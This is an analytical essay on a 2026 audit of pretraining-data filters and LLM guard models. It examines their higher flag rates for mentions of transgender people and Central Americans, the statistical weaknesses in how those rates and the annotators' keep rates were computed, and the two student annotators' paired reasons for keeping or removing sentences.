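The most striking figures in the 2026 audit are about identity. Each percentage below is a share of the sentences that mention the group.

| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people |
|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Hatebase list | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% |
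| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The Shutterstock list and all three guard models flagged mentions of transgender people about one and a half to two times as often as mentions of cisgender people. They also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Stranisci and colleagues call this "epistemic erasure" because filters remove such text before training and guard models can suppress it again when the trained model is in use.

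However, the researchers calculated these rates only on the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged. Among those that mentioned transgender people, the Shutterstock list flagged 76.8%. This doesn't show how often the list flags such sentences on the web.

The comparison between groups can also mislead. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, and the word list flags 20 in each. The other filters flag 20 different sentences about the first group but only 5 about the second. The flagged set then contains 40 sentences about the first group and 25 about the second. The word list's rate is 50% for the first group and 80% for the second, even though it flagged the same number of sentences about each.

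The guard models' rates have a similar weakness. If more of the flagged sentences about transgender people are pornographic, a guard model would flag more of them even if it treated ordinary mentions of both groups alike. None of this shows that the filters are fair to transgender people, and Dodge and colleagues' audit of C4 makes bias plausible. But measuring that bias would require rates for all of the audit's sentences, including the unflagged ones.

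The same problem affects the audit's highest figure. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.9%, compared with 26.2% for other regions. The 99.3% is a share of flagged sentences only, so the list might flag 1% or 50% of all web sentences that mention Central Americans. When Stranisci and Hardmeier ran the same list on all the names in their samples, it removed at most 4.2% of any group's mentions.

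Rates so close to 100% could come from a few adult sites that repeat the same phrases on many pages. This is a guess, but it fits the low rates for Dolma's classifier (8.1%) and the Hatebase list (0.2%), which are mainly meant to detect abuse.

### What two students would have removed

Stranisci and colleagues then had two linguistics students, a man and a woman, read 500 of the sentences. The students decided whether to remove each one and could note what harm might come from keeping it and from removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters had flagged and 91.3% of those the guard models had flagged.

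These figures suggest that about nine in ten flags are wrong, but they depend heavily on how the researchers chose the sentences. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the filters and guard models disagreed. This helps to find interesting cases but makes the sample a poor basis for estimating an error rate, because a sentence that only one system flags is more likely to be harmless.

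Suppose several systems agree on 70% of the flagged sentences in a corpus, and people would keep 60% of those. Only one system flags each of the other 30%, and people would keep 95% of them. People would then keep about 71% of all flagged sentences. But they would keep 88% of a sample in which several systems agreed on only 20% of the flagged sentences. The researchers could correct for this difference by weighting each type of sentence by how common it is in the corpus.

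The students also disagreed with each other more than the headline figures suggest. They gave the same answer for 85% of the 500 sentences, with a kappa of 0.46, and disagreed on the other 75. If each removed about the same number, each would have removed about 83 sentences, including 46 that both removed.

The results therefore depend heavily on how the researchers treated those splits. The students kept about 91% of the whole sample if a sentence counts as removed only when both chose to remove it, and about 76% if one student's choice is enough. The paper gives "pooled" verdicts without explaining which rule it used. If removal requires both students to agree, they kept flagged sentences about as often as sentences in general, so in this sample a flag was hardly any guide to what they would remove.

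The question may also have made the students more likely to keep texts. The researchers asked them to weigh the downsides of keeping a text against those of removing it, which brings to mind losses that an annotator for a toxicity dataset would never consider. This is arguably the better question for a corpus filter.

Stranisci and colleagues describe the exercise as a first pass and say that two annotators can't represent the range of opinion about harm. Other evidence suggests that the direction of their result is right, at least for some classifiers. For *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers checked 975 pretraining documents that a safety classifier had rated severely harmful. They confirmed only 2.7% as severe and found 61% to be benign. Typical mistakes included source code, chemical safety data sheets and records of who owns a web address. This classifier scored whole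 documents, so its errors can't all come from judging a single sentence without its context.

### Keeping and removing the same kind of sentence

The students' reasons are more informative than the percentages. The researchers sorted the written comments into categories and paired reasons for removing a sentence with reasons for keeping one on a similar subject.

| Subject | Reason to remove | Sentences | Reason to keep | Sentences |
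|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex work | Treats sex workers as goods | 41 | Makes sex workers visible | 22 |
| Race | Objectifies people by race | 32 | Represents a group | 37 |
| Politics | Slanted framing | 17 | A political viewpoint | 54 |
| Risk | Invites risky behaviour | 35 | Practical information | 76 |
| Hate | Hate speech or discrimination | 14 | First-person testimony | 16 |

The two examples for sex work are so similar that no classifier could learn a consistent rule from their labels. One sentence promotes webcam performers who use sex toys, and an annotator objected that it objectifies sex workers. The other advertises call girls in Hyderabad as professional and attractive, and an annotator wanted to keep it because some sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. Both are advertisements. All four filters passed them, and all three guard models classified them as unsafe.

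Some of the pairs do differ in whether they encourage or inform. Under "risk", one sentence advertises cannabis sweets, which an annotator called a possible "soft invitation" to use the drug. Another explains how someone scrapes a wart to examine it, and an annotator wanted to keep it for people with the condition. The advertisement encourages readers to take a risk, which is close to endorsement, while the wart sentence gives information. Dolma's classifier flagged the wart sentence and passed the advertisement.

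Practical information was the most common of these reasons for keeping a sentence, so much of what the students wanted to keep was close to instruction, the category some developers most want to remove. The two aims needn't conflict, because some instructions, such as how to examine a wart, don't help anyone do harm.

The difference between the pair under "hate" is whether a slur is used or mentioned. Testimony can repeat the same slur as an attack, and the students had only one sentence in which to tell the two apart.

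The most lopsided disagreement was over a sentence claiming that the Democratic Party is using asylum to bring in large numbers of foreign voters. No filter flagged it, but every guard model did. One annotator would have kept it to preserve a political point of view, though the students removed other sentences for slanted framing, which this one also has. A developer who keeps all partisan claims would get a quite different corpus from one who removes those that make false accusations against a group.

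The pairs in the table suggest why the two students' agreement was only moderate. Both could recognise an advertisement for sex work or a partisan claim without sharing a rule for whether a language model should learn from it. But each count comes from comments on different sentences, so the table doesn't show that the students disagreed about any particular sentence. One of the researchers also assigned all the final categories, and a second person might have sorted the comments differently.
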